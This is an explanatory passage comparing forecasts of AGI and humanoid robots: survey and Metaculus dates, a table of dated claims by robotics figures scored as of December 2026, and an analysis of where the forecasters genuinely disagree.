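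The panel has also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In the spring 2026 results in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thinks is 80% likely, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so an AI system could meet it without being able to do physical work.

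Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two popular questions about AGI, and only one involves a robot. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028. This system would have to pass four tests that need no body, such as a mathematics exam and an old video game. The forecasters expected the first "general" AI in October 2032. That system would have to pass a harder conversation test, as well as tests of knowledge and programming. It would also have to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions "when equipped with appropriate actuators".

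These forecasters therefore allow about four years for the robot and all the other extra requirements, compared with the decades between the two dates in the AI Impacts surveys. But the robot only has to build a model car, and a single demonstration is enough, so it doesn't have to be shaped like a person, cost less than a worker or succeed every time. The model has hundreds of small parts and takes many hours to build, so a robot that could build it would be an impressive advance on Holson's household tasks, though still far short of a general-purpose humanoid.

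### Dated claims about humanoids

People who build or study robots have made their own forecasts, usually without saying which kind of robot they mean. Some were talking about robots of any shape. The table sorts the forecasts by target.

| Speaker, place and date | Claim | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful humanoid** | | | |
| Musk, post on X, July 2024 | "Genuinely useful" humanoids in Tesla's own factories | End of 2025 | Not true; in January 2026 Musk said the factories weren't using them in any material way |
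| Musk, same post | "Hopefully, high production for other companies" | End of 2026 | Not on course; Tesla only started production this year |
| Huang, Nvidia conference, March 2025 | Wide use in factories in less than five years | Early 2030 | Not yet due |
| Levine, interview with Patel, September 2025 | Robots start to improve through useful work within a year or two | 2026 to 2027 | Partly true: robots running his company's model pack real orders |
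| Brooks, essay, September 2025 | Profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away | After 2035 | Not yet due |
| Gajewski, Hindustan Times, December 2026 | A robot that assembles copies of itself in less than two years | Late 2028 | Not yet due |
| **General-purpose humanoid** | | | |
| Adcock, post on X, around New Year 2026 | Humanoids will do unsupervised work for days in homes they have never seen | End of 2026 | Not shown; Figure's robots finished 56% of single chores in unfamiliar homes |
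| Musk, Davos, January 2026 | Tesla will sell the public a robot that can do almost anything its owner asks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Levine, interview with Patel, September 2025 | A robot that can run a household (median estimate) | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Goldberg, interview, summer 2025 | Humanoids won't match human skills in two, five or even ten years | After 2035 | Not yet due |
| Brooks, post on Bluesky, March 2025 | Robot dexterity will stay far below that of human hands | Beyond 2036 | Not yet due |
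| **Full automation of labour** | | | |
| Musk, investment forum, November 2025 | Work will be optional in 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 | Not yet due |

Some of these claims are hard to classify. A robot that assembles copies of itself would do a single job in a prepared workshop, so it counts here as a useful robot, but the job is so intricate that the robot could probably do many others. Musk's remark about optional work is a weaker claim than full automation, since people could stop needing to work while still being better than machines at a few jobs.

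Only a few of the forecast dates have passed. The clearest failure is Musk's forecast of useful robots in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, and Adcock's forecast will very probably fail within weeks. Both forecasts resemble the early ones for self-driving cars, but two failures by people who sell robots are weak evidence about Levine's more cautious dates.

Nobody can confirm the sceptics' claims before 2035, although a capable enough robot could refute them at any time. Brooks's prediction about hands will be hard to score even then. In his January 2026 scorecard, he repeats that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands". The word "deployable" excludes hands that work only in a laboratory, but he doesn't say how well a deployable hand would have to perform to prove him wrong. The prediction would be easier to judge if he named some tasks, such as threading a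 needle or rewiring a socket, and said how often a robot on sale in 2036 would fail at them.

### How much disagreement is left

The earliest date in the table is 2025, and AI Impacts' most recent forecast for all occupations is 2098. Much of that 73-year range comes from comparing forecasts of different things. Huang and Goldberg, for example, may not disagree. Factories could be full of humanoids carrying crates in 2030, as Huang expects, even if no humanoid can match a plumber before 2035, as Goldberg expects. Brooks could accept this too if the crate carriers had simple grippers, although he doubts legs would be worth the trouble.

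Once the claims are sorted, the forecasters still disagree about general-purpose humanoids. Adcock, Musk and Levine give dates from 2026 to 2030, whereas Goldberg and Brooks rule them out until at least the mid-2030s. The two sides are at least five years apart, and possibly several decades, because Goldberg and Brooks give only an earliest date. Levine is closer to them than his date suggests, because it is a median. He thinks there is about an even chance that a household robot will take longer than 2030, and he could consistently give a fair chance to 2036 or later.

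Forecasts vary most for full automation, even though they nominally describe the same thing. The surveyed AI researchers' date for automating all tasks, 2042, is within Musk's range of 2035 to 2045, but their date for all occupations, 2098, is 53 years after that range ends. Someone could therefore cite the same survey to show either that AI researchers agree with Musk or that they expect full automation about half a century later than he does.
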